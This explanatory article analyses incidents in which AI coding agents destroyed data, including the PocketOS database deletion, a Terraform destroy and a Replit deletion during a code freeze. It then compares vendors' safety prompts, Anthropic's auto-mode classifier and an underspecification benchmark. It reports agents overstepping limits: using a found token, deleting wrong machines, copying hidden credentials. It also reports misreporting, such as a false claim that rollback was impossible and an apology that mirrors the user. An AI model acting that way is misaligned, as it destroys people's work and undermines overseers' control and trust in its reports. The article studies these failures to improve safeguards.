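Permission still matters after the path is resolved, because the agent can have the right folder and be wrong about whether anyone needs it. Docker reports that in early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov allowed Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, to delete temporary Office files from his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. Vaughan cites a Codex user who lost a whole project in April 2026 when the agent judged that its rewrite from Python to Go was complete enough, and auto-review approved the deletion. Vaughan names Sol as the model,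 which must be wrong, since Sol came out in July.

*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the thread about the Windows app, also includes a simpler request, that Codex move deleted files to the Recycle Bin by default. This would have saved Davidov's photos. It would also have left the developer's live files in place, because moving a folder within the same drive doesn't affect the files its links lead to. Trashed files take up space until someone empties the trash, though, and agents often delete files because the disk is full.

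## Production databases and cloud infrastructure

An agent that deletes a production database can interrupt a service for every customer at once, while the loss from a deleted folder usually falls on the person who started the agent.

Suppose Maya's bakery now takes cake orders online. Her production system is the live website and the database of real orders. She tries out changes first on a staging copy, which has a database of invented orders. She keeps the two systems nearly identical because a staging copy that behaved differently would be a poor test. The only difference an agent sees may be the database address in a settings file.

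### Migrations, tokens and Terraform

Programmers change a database's structure of tables and columns with migrations, short scripts that might, for example, add an allergens column to the table of cakes. They keep these scripts in order in a folder, so that a tool can build the same structure anywhere by running them all. If somebody changes the live database by hand, it no longer matches the folder, which programmers call drift. Prisma, the company behind a popular migration tool, says the tool used to respond to drift by offering to reset the database, with a warning that all data would be lost. A reset is fine when the database holds only Maya's invented orders, but in production it would rebuild the tables without her data.

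An access token is a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove it has permission. The cloud provider, the company that runs Maya's servers, checks the token but doesn't know who is using it, so an agent that finds her token in a file can do anything the token allows.

Infrastructure tools such as Terraform let a programmer describe servers, networks and databases in text files and create them all with one command. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in that record. This is a convenient way to clear away a test setup if the record contains nothing else.

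Tom's Hardware reports that a developer named Grigorev had Claude Code working on his cloud setup when the agent ran `terraform destroy` to start again cleanly. But the state file also covered another of his sites, DataTalks.Club. The command wiped the setup for both sites, including a database with 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

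Mistakes spread faster in a production database than in Git. If an agent pushes a bad commit, Tom's copy of the project doesn't change until he updates it. Maya's customers all read from the same tables, so if an agent drops the orders table, the next person to open the order page gets an error. Her only other copy is a backup, and as Grigorev found, the same command may delete that too.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

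PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to Friday, April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

According to Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It needed a token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete storage.

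The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Within nine seconds, the request had deleted the production database and the volume-level backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses, which were his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

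### Railway's reply

Railway published its own account a few days later. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the request and the token but disagrees with Crane about how Railway's permissions work.

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, down to a single project or environment, and that this one had the widest access available. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point, because Railway's narrower tokens limit which projects or environments a token works in, while Crane wanted to limit which operations it can perform. If PocketOS needed the token for its live service's domains, a token confined to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

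Railway's more important admission was that it waited 48 hours before removing the data when a person deleted a volume through its website, which left time to undo the deletion, but removed the data immediately when a program deleted the volume through the API. An agent will usually use the API. Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum about a deletion on April 13, an employee explained it to another customer who had lost a database this way.

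Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Abdelwahab says the problem can't recur. That is reasonable if he means permanent loss, provided somebody notices within two days. The delay probably wouldn't keep the customer's service running in the meantime.

Crane asked for confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his examples is typing the volume's name, which an agent can do as easily as a person. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, would be an obstacle, at least for an agent that can't read the owner's messages.

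Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that ABC News asked both companies for comment, but the article contains no reply from either.

### How much came back

Crane's article, often the only source people read, ends with a three-month gap in the data, but that was out of date within about two days. Crane then posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. Tom's Hardware says "apparently in full", which is the safest wording because nobody has published a comparison of the database before and after.

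Crane complained that Railway had no answer after more than 30 hours, but Leib quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes". Cooper told ABC the same. Both accounts can be true if the 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch directly. Crane also reports that Cooper replied to his public post on the day of the deletion, so it is unclear why nobody started the recovery then.

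It is also unclear what happened to the backups. Crane believed the agent had destroyed them, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them "look unavailable in the UI". Customers had no way to tell whether a backup was hidden or deleted. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

Crane could not reverse the PocketOS deletion himself, but Railway could. Other customers seem to have had less luck. In the April 13 case, the Railway employee called the deletion permanent. When shkumbin pleaded for a one-time exception in *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, Railway's support bot answered that Railway reserved its platform-level tools for catastrophic cases. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time ABC covered it. That attention may have helped him, though the cases may also differ technically.

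### Whether the Git rule covered an API call

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a system rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands (like push --force, hard reset, etc)" unless the user explicitly requested them. The wording is the same as in Claude Code's Git Safety Protocol, and Crane says it is consistent with Cursor's documented prompt.

Read literally, the rule didn't apply to the deletion. Its "etc" covers only other Git commands, and the agent made the deletion with `curl`, a program that sends requests over the internet.

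The argument for applying the rule anyway is that its purpose is presumably to stop an agent from destroying work on its own initiative. If an agent needs permission for a hard reset, it should also need permission for this deletion, which was objectionable for the same reasons and on a far larger scale. The agent made this argument itself in its answer, where it called the deletion "far worse than a force push".

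This is a convincing argument about what the agent should have done, but it is weaker as an interpretation of the rule, because if only purpose mattered, the word "git" would make no difference. There are good reasons to include that word. Users routinely want agents to delete build folders and drop test tables without asking, and a ban on every destructive command would interrupt that work. An agent that extends a Git rule by analogy also has to decide where to stop, since restarting a server or cancelling a subscription can be destructive too, in some sense.

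A model that reads its rules literally may take a detailed ban on Git commands as a sign that other commands are allowed. A vendor that relies on the purpose of that ban to cover more than Git is therefore trusting the model to extend a rule about force pushes to deleting storage volumes while it is trying to get past an obstacle.

Crane says that the agent violated Cursor's "don't run destructive operations" rule, but his paraphrase leaves out the word "git", which makes the violation look much clearer than it was. The PocketOS incident is good evidence that a prompt with a Git rule doesn't protect a database, though it only weakly supports the claim that the model disobeyed that rule.

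The agent also quoted "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", which sounds like one of PocketOS's own project rules. If the agent guessed that the volume belonged only to staging, it broke that rule as written. But the rule is hard to follow, because a model with a mistaken assumption often has no sign that it is guessing.

A rule about credentials, such as one limiting the agent to tokens the user has supplied for the current task, would have worked better. It would have applied literally, and before the deletion. The agent could have followed it without knowing how Railway's storage worked, since it only had to know that it had found the token in an unrelated file. Anthropic's engineers already list using a found credential among the overeager actions they have seen.

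### The confession as evidence

Crane presents the agent's answer as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing", and most headlines did the same. The answer is poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

A model writes such an answer like any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. That conversation includes the earlier commands, their output and anything the model wrote between them, but the model has no separate record of what caused it to choose one command over another. The question also implies that there was a fault to explain, and the prompt lists rules the model can confess to breaking. A model would probably produce much the same apology whether the cause was a wrong assumption about staging, a misread identifier or something else.

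One reason for doubt is that the agent claims to have violated "every principle I was given", including the Git rule, which it hadn't literally violated. That looks more like agreement with an upset user than analysis. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* similarly compares agents to obsequious chatbots. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them come from the chatbot.

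Some parts of the answer can still be useful. The quoted Git rule matches other copies of the prompt. The claim about staging fits the command, so it's a reasonable hypothesis. Testing it would require the steps before the deletion, which would show whether the agent had looked up the volume and whether any output had labelled it as production. Crane prints the final request and the apology, but not those steps.

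### Replit, Amazon and Claude Opus 5

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports on the best-known earlier case, from July 2025, in which a Replit agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change anything. Replit is a service for building apps by chatting with an AI. The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, said he had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes.

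A ban on all changes covers deleting a database on any reading, so the wording wasn't at fault, and Replit is a clearer case of disobedience than PocketOS. Lemkin also said that the agent told him he couldn't roll the database back, but that the rollback worked when he tried it. An agent's report after an accident can therefore be wrong even about whether the data is gone.

Amazon's case is more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, the previous December. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool could have led to the same result. It added that the interruption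 affected only the service customers use to track their spending, and only in one region.

Amazon is right that the excessive permissions made the outage possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose to delete a live environment. A human engineer with the same permissions might well have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon's account leaves out the reason for the agent's choice, which is what matters for the wording of prompts.

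In the third case, from July 2026, the command looked harmless. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems unattended. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma uses a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds from the migration scripts. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database.

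Prisma reset the database, erasing the data in all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated migration folder had no script to create them. The agent stopped soon afterwards, told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) notes that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The account comes entirely from the developer's own Reddit post, but the mechanism it describes is right, since Prisma is designed to empty the shadow database.

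Prisma has tried to make its tool safer for agents. Version 6.5 stopped offering resets, and when version 6.15 detects an agent, it refuses to run the most destructive commands until a human explicitly consents. Version 6.15 came out about a year before this accident, so either the project used an older version, the tool didn't detect the agent, or the check didn't count a comparison as destructive. Prisma says such warnings aren't enough and the tool should make the catastrophic action impossible to start.

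### What Claude Code's prompt covers

Claude Code's section on risky actions is much broader than the Git rule. Under it, the model should confirm before dropping database tables or changing shared infrastructure or permissions. The PocketOS agent ran on an Anthropic model but probably never received this text, because its system prompt came from Cursor.

The table applies both rules to three of the accidents.

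| What the agent ran | Ban on destructive Git commands | Claude Code's section | Why an agent might still go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A `volumeDelete` request to Railway | Doesn't apply | Applies, as a destructive change to infrastructure | It thinks that the volume is only for staging |
| `terraform destroy` | Doesn't apply | Applies, for the same reason | It doesn't realise that the state file covers a second site |
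| `prisma migrate diff` with the live database as the shadow | Doesn't apply | Applies to the result, since the command empties or drops tables | The command's name suggests a comparison |

Asking first would have been more likely to help at PocketOS than in the cases of deleted home folders, where the agent thought it was removing its own temporary files. Even if its mistaken assumption had been correct, the PocketOS agent would still have been deleting one of the company's database volumes to fix a login problem, and Crane could have refused on those facts alone. In the Prisma case, the agent would have had no obvious reason to ask.

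Anthropic's lists don't mention production databases by name. That keeps them general, but the model has to work out which database it is connected to, and this is what went wrong in the Prisma case. A useful addition would be a rule requiring the agent to print the database's address and identify its environment before running any command that can change the database's structure, similar to printing the full path before deleting a folder. In the Prisma case, the agent would then have seen the production address in the place reserved for a disposable database.

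Even a perfect rule would not justify giving the agent the token. Abdelwahab argues that people know what "production" means even when an API handles it the same way as staging, whereas agents often don't. This somewhat overstates people's reliability, since programmers have long run commands against the wrong database by mistake. But it still supports his advice that a token's scope should match the task. For a job in staging, that would mean a token that doesn't work in production.

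### Why app builders need more detailed rules

App builders such as Replit, Lovable and Bolt do more than a coding agent in a terminal. A user who may never have seen a database table describes an app in a chat, and the product writes the code, runs it, and often sets up the database too.

Dropping a table is rare in Claude Code, so a general instruction to ask first causes few interruptions. App builders change the database routinely, because almost every new feature needs somewhere to store its data. Their vendors therefore have to tell the model how to make changes safely, as well as when to stop.

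Suppose Maya had built her shop in an app builder and asked it to rename the column "price" to "price_eur". The agent could write this migration:

```
ALTER TABLE cakes RENAME COLUMN price TO price_eur;
```

Or it could write this one:

```
ALTER TABLE cakes DROP COLUMN price;
ALTER TABLE cakes ADD COLUMN price_eur numeric;
```

Both versions leave a table with the right columns, so a test that checks only the structure would pass either way, but the second version deletes every price. Maya asked for the change, so a rule that bans destructive actions "unless the user asks" might not help, and she wouldn't understand a permission prompt that showed her these lines.

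The prompt of bolt.diy, the open-source version of Bolt, addresses this kind of mistake. The 2025 version, available in a public repository, requires that users never lose their data. It forbids operations such as `DROP` and `DELETE` where they could cause data loss, and gives renaming tables and changing column types as examples of when this could happen. The model must also put each change in a new migration file instead of editing an old one, so that the folder keeps matching the database. Unlike most of the Git rules, the ban on destructive operations has no exception for explicit requests. This is strict, since Maya may have a good reason to delete last year's test orders, but it suits users who can't judge what a migration will do.

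App builders also need separate rules for data because restoring an earlier version of an app may not restore its data. If a database column of prices is deleted, Git can restore the earlier code but not the prices, which were never in Git. Restoring the whole database from a backup would erase every order placed since the backup.

Unlike Cursor or Claude Code, an app builder controls the database and can keep the agent away from the live one. After Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. If the agent then drops a table by mistake while building a feature, customers don't lose their orders. The remaining risk is in applying the finished migration to the live database, where the two versions of Maya's rename would still have very different results.

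## What counts as permission

Most of the rules described so far allow the agent to run the command if the user explicitly requests it. Vendors rarely define what counts as an explicit request, and a loose definition can undo the ban, for example if a model treats "tidy up" as a request for `git clean -f`.

A definition of permission has to specify whether the user must name the command or only the result she wants, and how precisely she must identify the folder, branch or server. It also has to specify how long her approval lasts and whether anyone else can give it.

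### Naming the command or the result

OpenAI's examples of simple requests that can hide destructive commands, "clean the folder" and "reset the branch", are good test cases. Both share a word with a Git command, so a model can easily take them as requests for that command. Maya's branch has a staged headline, unstaged prices, an untracked notes.txt and two commits she hasn't pushed. Each phrase could mean several things there:

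| Request | What Maya might mean | Command | What she could lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean the folder | Remove leftover build files | `rm -r dist` | Nothing she needs |
| Clean the folder | Remove files Git doesn't track | `git clean -f` | notes.txt |
| Clean the folder | Set all uncommitted work aside | `git stash -u` | Nothing, if she knows where it went |
| Reset the branch | Undo the last commit but keep its edits | `git reset --soft HEAD~1` | Nothing |
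| Reset the branch | Go back to the last commit | `git reset --hard` | The prices, and probably the headline |
| Reset the branch | Match the server | `git reset --hard origin/spring-menu` | The same edits, and both commits unless she recovers them in time |

In version 2.1.69 (March 2026), Claude Code's Git rules advise the model to run destructive commands only on "direct instructions". On a strict reading, Maya would have to ask for a hard reset by name. That is hard for users who don't know Git, and naming the command doesn't guarantee consent, since a beginner could copy `git reset --hard` from a forum without agreeing to lose her prices.

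Anthropic used a different test in Claude Code 2.1.183, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (June 19, 2026) covered. The change applies to auto mode, in which, Anthropic explains, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's release notes, auto mode now blocks `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` "when you didn't ask to discard local work". The user has to ask for work to be discarded but doesn't have to use Git terms. "Throw away everything I did since lunch" should be enough, but "Reset the branch" probably isn't, because it doesn't mention discarding anything.

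This seems the better test, since Maya would object to the loss whichever command caused it, but it is harder to apply. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where the classifier identified a force push as dangerous but wrongly treated "clean up the PR" as consent. A force push is one way to tidy a pull request, but the user hadn't mentioned replacing commits on the server, and an explicit request has to cover that loss as well as the goal.

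The classifier's instructions also treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a similar rule in its prompt for Gemini models, according to an undated copy in Google's code archive. If the user asks how to do something, the model should explain first instead of doing it.

### How specific the target must be

Users often ask for a deletion without saying exactly what to delete, so the agent chooses. Anthropic gives two examples adapted from its internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

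In version 2.1.183, auto mode blocks `terraform destroy` and the equivalent commands in the infrastructure tools Pulumi and CDK unless the user asked to destroy that specific stack, meaning the group of servers, databases and other resources that the tool manages together. A request to "delete the test setup" might not be enough if there are two.

The rule on local work is less strict, because "discard my changes" can cover every edited file in the folder. The difference makes sense, since a stack may serve customers, while Maya's edits affect mainly her. But a user can name a stack without knowing what is in it. Grigorev's state file covered a second website, and if he had asked the agent to destroy that stack by name, the new rule would have allowed the command.

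The classifier also lacks some of the information needed to check a target. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the commands' output so that instructions hidden in a file or web page can't influence the classifier. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

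Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the commands, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

### What agents do with unclear instructions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents handle such gaps. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, published in July 2026, contains 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Two, git-reset-branch and git-clean-generated, are close to the test phrases above, but the paper reports results by category, not by task.

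The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction for each task and derived 31 others from it, for a total of 2,208 prompts. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the target (four levels), and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one (two levels). The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour should come from the wording. A script compared the environment before and after each run and recorded a violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or used a broader or more destructive operation than the task needed.

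Five combinations of agent and model ran with confirmations turned off: Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex with Codex-5.1-mini, and OpenCode with each of those models and with DeepSeek-v4.

The abstract reports violations in 55.8–67.8% "of runs", but these percentages count only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 27.0% for Claude Code with Haiku to 46.3% for OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4. Both agents committed violations in roughly 56% of the runs in which they acted. OpenCode's overall rate was higher because it acted in 83% of its runs, compared with about 48% for Claude Code.

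The table shows how each kind of vagueness changed the results, from the clearest level to the least clear, or from a contained system to a shared one. The figures combine all five agents and give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4.

| What the researchers varied | Runs in which the agent acted | Share of those runs without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How clearly the instruction stated the action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
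| How precisely it identified the target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Contained or shared system | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

How clearly the target was identified mattered most. When a phrase such as "the old one" could refer to several objects, agents still acted in most runs, and more than 90% of those runs ended in a violation. Even when the target was fully identified, about a third ended in a violation.

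The last row suggests that a rule like the one in Claude Code's prompt, which tells the model to consider an action's blast radius, may not work well. Claude Code with Haiku acted in 50.0% of runs on contained systems and 46.8% of runs on shared ones, so hints that a system was shared or in production had little effect. But those hints appeared only in the wording of the instruction, and the researchers didn't compare prompts with and without the rule.

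Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, presumably because "which of these three branches?" is an easy question to write. Codex-5.1-mini also asked more often in Codex (31.8% of runs) than in OpenCode (10.5%), and the researchers suspect that Codex makes it easier to ask the user a question.

These rates don't predict how often a current agent causes damage in ordinary use. The models were mostly small, the environments were simplified, and at least half the levels of target certainty were deliberately vague. Each task also had a single correct action, so a sensible alternative could count as a violation. The comparison between vague and precise targets is more reliable because only the wording changed.

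### How long an approval lasts

In the early-2026 prompt that *Claude Code CLI System Prompt* reproduces, Anthropic tells the agent that a user who approves an action once, such as a push, has not approved it in all contexts: "Authorization stands for the scope specified, not beyond." If Maya approves a push of the photo gallery and the agent finishes the contact form an hour later, it has to ask again before pushing the form. She had a chance to look at the gallery before it went to Tom, but she may not have looked at the form.

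The same prompt lets the agent proceed without confirmation if the user explicitly asks it to work more autonomously, though it should still consider the risks. Anthropic doesn't specify which actions such a request covers. "Work on your own until the gallery is finished" plausibly covers ordinary commits to the gallery. It shouldn't cover a force push, given the rule on scope, but a model could cite the sentence on autonomy to justify either.

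Judging whether an approval still applies seems harder than recognising danger. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let through about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but misjudged the consent. It sometimes treated approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval of the new one. Nine cases is a small sample, but Anthropic also reports that it tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

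In Claude Code 2.1.183, auto mode blocks `git commit --amend` when the agent didn't make the commit in the current session. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, version 2.0 had the agent check the commit's authorship, which doesn't work well when the agent commits under the user's name. Auto mode's classifier can instead look for the original commit among the session's commands.

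The session is a rough boundary, since a commit the same agent made yesterday no longer qualifies. This is a minor problem, because the agent can make a new commit instead. A user who asks the agent to amend her own commit might have more trouble. The release notes contain no exception for this case, although the classifier's general instructions on user intent may provide one.

Refusals also have a scope. The early-2026 prompt tells the model not to repeat the exact tool call the user denied, and to think about why the user denied it. If Maya refuses `rm notes.txt`, the model could still delete the file with `git clean -f`. The ban on repetition doesn't cover that call, so her refusal protects the file only if the model works out her reason.

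### Who can give permission

The early-2026 prompt lets Maya authorise actions in advance through "durable instructions like CLAUDE.md files". A line such as "push to spring-menu after every passing test" would replace dozens of confirmations, and it is more precise than most things people type during a session.

A file is weaker evidence of who gave the permission. Teams often share CLAUDE.md through Git, so Tom could have written the line about pushing, perhaps for a different branch. The agent can also edit the file. Anthropic's sentence doesn't distinguish between these authors.

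Claude Code's own hooks, scripts that run on events such as tool calls, raise the same problem. The prompt tells the model to treat their feedback "as coming from the user". This is reasonable for a script Maya wrote, but less so for one that came with a project's settings.

Version 2.1.183 also stopped Claude Code from treating messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic notifications from other services) as if the user had typed them. According to the release notes, such messages "can no longer approve a pending action" in auto mode. Before the fix, if the agent had asked Maya whether to delete the old photos and then received a scheduled message to continue with the website, it could have taken that message as her answer.

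Sub-agents create a similar confusion. When the main agent delegates part of a job to a sub-agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever it tells the sub-agent to do looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at the handover, when the classifier can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

This leaves open whether Maya is entitled to give permission. Claude Code's Git rules allow a force push to spring-menu if she explicitly requests it, even though the push would remove Tom's commit. They require a warning only for force pushes to main or master. The exception for explicit requests treats the person giving instructions as the owner of whatever the command affects, which is usually right on a laptop but often wrong on a shared server.

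### Permission by default

The paragraph that Milco found in Claude Code in July 2026 tells the agent to proceed with reversible actions without asking and to stop only for destructive actions or "genuine scope changes the user must decide". The agent may offer further work at the end, but it should not ask for permission before starting.

Whether the agent asks the user before acting depends on how it classifies the action. Suppose the agent has made a bad edit to prices.csv, which also contains prices that the user, Maya, hasn't committed. The agent could undo its edit with `git restore prices.csv`. If it reasons that the file is recoverable because it is in Git, it runs the command and erases Maya's prices. If it notices her uncommitted prices, it classifies the command as destructive and asks her first.

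Claude Code's section on risky actions also lets the model take local, reversible actions freely, so the model has to classify actions correctly there too. But that section tells the model to ask when in doubt, whereas the autonomy paragraph warns it that asking will block the work. Mistaking a reversible action for a destructive one leads to an unnecessary question, but the opposite mistake can destroy data before the user has a chance to correct it. The GPT-5.6 agents that deleted home folders made this second kind of mistake, believing they were removing temporary files.

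Some actions can count as both destructive and reversible. Anthropic lists deleting a branch as destructive, so the agent should stop before it deletes Maya's redesign branch. But she could still recover the branch for a while, so the agent could also use the sentence about reversible actions as a reason to go ahead.

The best argument for the paragraph is that agents can ask for permission too often. Constant prompts delay the work, and users tend to approve them without much thought. OpenAI also treats needless questions as a fault. One test in its card for GPT-5.6 checks whether an agent asks for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires it.

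Milco's solution was a standing instruction in CLAUDE.md that cancels the paragraph and tells the agent to ask the user about every technical decision with "more than one defensible resolution". Most programming decisions fit that description, so the agent would ask many questions. A narrower instruction could keep the permission to proceed but require the agent to check for uncommitted work before it calls an action reversible.

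### GPT-5.6 Sol and actions nobody prohibited

In the card, OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding tasks mainly to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively, by "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". The usual exception works the other way, forbidding a destructive action unless the user asks for it. A model that assumes permission may treat any command missing from a vendor's list of prohibited commands as allowed.

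The card's clearest example comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (rented computers that run as software on a larger one). Sol couldn't find their names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git repository. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

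The user had named the action and the exact targets, so a stricter definition of an explicit request would not have changed what they needed to type. Sol needed a rule for when a named target doesn't exist. Somebody might have already deleted the machines, or Sol might have been looking in the wrong place, and either is a reason to stop.

In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden stores of saved credentials and copied the credentials to another machine. Sol treated the user's approval of the goal as approval of the means, much as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found.

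OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI replayed internal coding sessions with Sol and with GPT-5.5 and found level 3 actions more often with Sol. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI saw no level 4 actions, which would be part of a broader misaligned plan.

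The card's text calls the absolute rates low but gives the figures only in a chart. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reads the longest bar as 0.00251, or about 1 in 400 tasks. thezvi's *GPT-5.6* gives the same rate and describes it as the rate of circumventing restrictions, so it is neither the total for level 3 nor the rate of unwanted deletions. "1 in 400 tasks" is also imprecise, because OpenAI graded only the final turn of each replayed session, and a long session has many turns in which something could go wrong.

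thezvi argues that 0.25% is not low, which seems right for a tool that people use all day. If the rate applied per task, a programmer who started 20 tasks a day would see such an action about once a month. It may not carry over to outside users, though. OpenAI's staff often use the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects are part of the cause. The replays also relied on simulated tools, although these were fairly convincing. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the replay 42% of the time.

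The findings stayed relevant to Codex users after the summer, because OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* notes that the July versions remained in use in Codex. OpenAI also observed that the effects can be stronger under system prompts that emphasise persistence. A system prompt that tells an agent to keep working until the job is done may therefore weaken its own instruction to stop and ask.

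## How the lists differ and what they show about expected failures

Of the agents compared here, Claude Code has the most detailed rules on destructive commands, while OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has almost none. Some of the differences come from where an agent works and what its sandbox already blocks, and some rules look as if one vendor took them from another. The lists are therefore an unreliable record of what each vendor's agent has broken in the past.

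### Cursor's built-in Git rules

The best source for Cursor's rules is a forum thread, *Composer 2.5 always on injected rules*. A user noticed seven blocks of instructions in every session with Composer 2.5, one of Cursor's own models, even on a new machine with an empty folder. According to the agent's summary of the Git block, it should commit only when the user explicitly asks and push only when asked. It shouldn't change the Git configuration, use `--no-verify`, force-push to main or run destructive Git commands unasked, and it may amend only under strict conditions.

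A reply in the thread confirmed that the blocks are built into Composer 2.5. Cursor's support repeated this in *Ghost User Rules still injected in Agent context*, a thread about version 3.5.38 (May 2026), and added that other models in Cursor have their own built-in instructions.

The summary is good evidence of what the rules cover but not of their exact wording. In *Tooling rules takes precedence over my project's rules*, a Cursor representative warns that a model can't accurately reproduce its system prompt, and in the same reply quotes a built-in ban on unrequested commits. But in *Cannot instruct agent to auto-commit*, a thread about version 2.6.20 (March 2026), apparently the same person writes that the prompt for local agents contains no Git restrictions. Both answers could be right if they were about different models, so it is unclear which Git rules apply when Cursor uses a model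 other than Composer.

### Devin's two rules on force pushes

Cognition's Devin works on its own virtual machine and usually delivers a pull request. An extracted copy of its prompt, *devin*, includes a clock that reads September 8, 2025. The prompt contains the rule "Never force push, instead ask the user for help if your push fails," but a few lines later it allows `git reset` and a force push to the existing branch when the agent is undoing work.

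The two lines are compatible if the first covers a push that the server rejected, where somebody else may have added a commit, and the second covers the agent's own pull request. Devin's branches normally start with "devin/", so the branch is probably its own. But Tom could have pushed a correction to that branch while reviewing it, and the second line doesn't require the agent to check for this.

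The prompt also bans `git add .`, and it bans changing the Git configuration unless the user asks. Devin commits as "Devin AI", so Tom can tell its commits from Maya's. He can't do that when Claude Code commits under Maya's name.

Devin's prompt has an unusual rule for Git pre-commit hooks that fail because of missing software. The agent must report the problem to the user and then find a way to continue without fixing it, usually by leaving the tests to the project's automated system. Skipping the hook may then be the only way to commit, so the rule comes close to encouraging a step that Anthropic forbids.

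### The rules side by side

In the table, "Not found in this text" means the text has no rule against the action, though the product may have one elsewhere. A dash means the comparison includes no prompt text for the product. The row for Codex CLI combines the prompt from version 0.148.0-alpha.5 with Mintlify's *Codex CLI System Prompt*, a summary of the August 2025 prompt. The open-source example is OpenCode, whose prompt for Gemini models is in Google's code archive.

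| Product and text | Force push | Discarding changes | Skipping hooks | Unrequested commits | Deleting files | Production |
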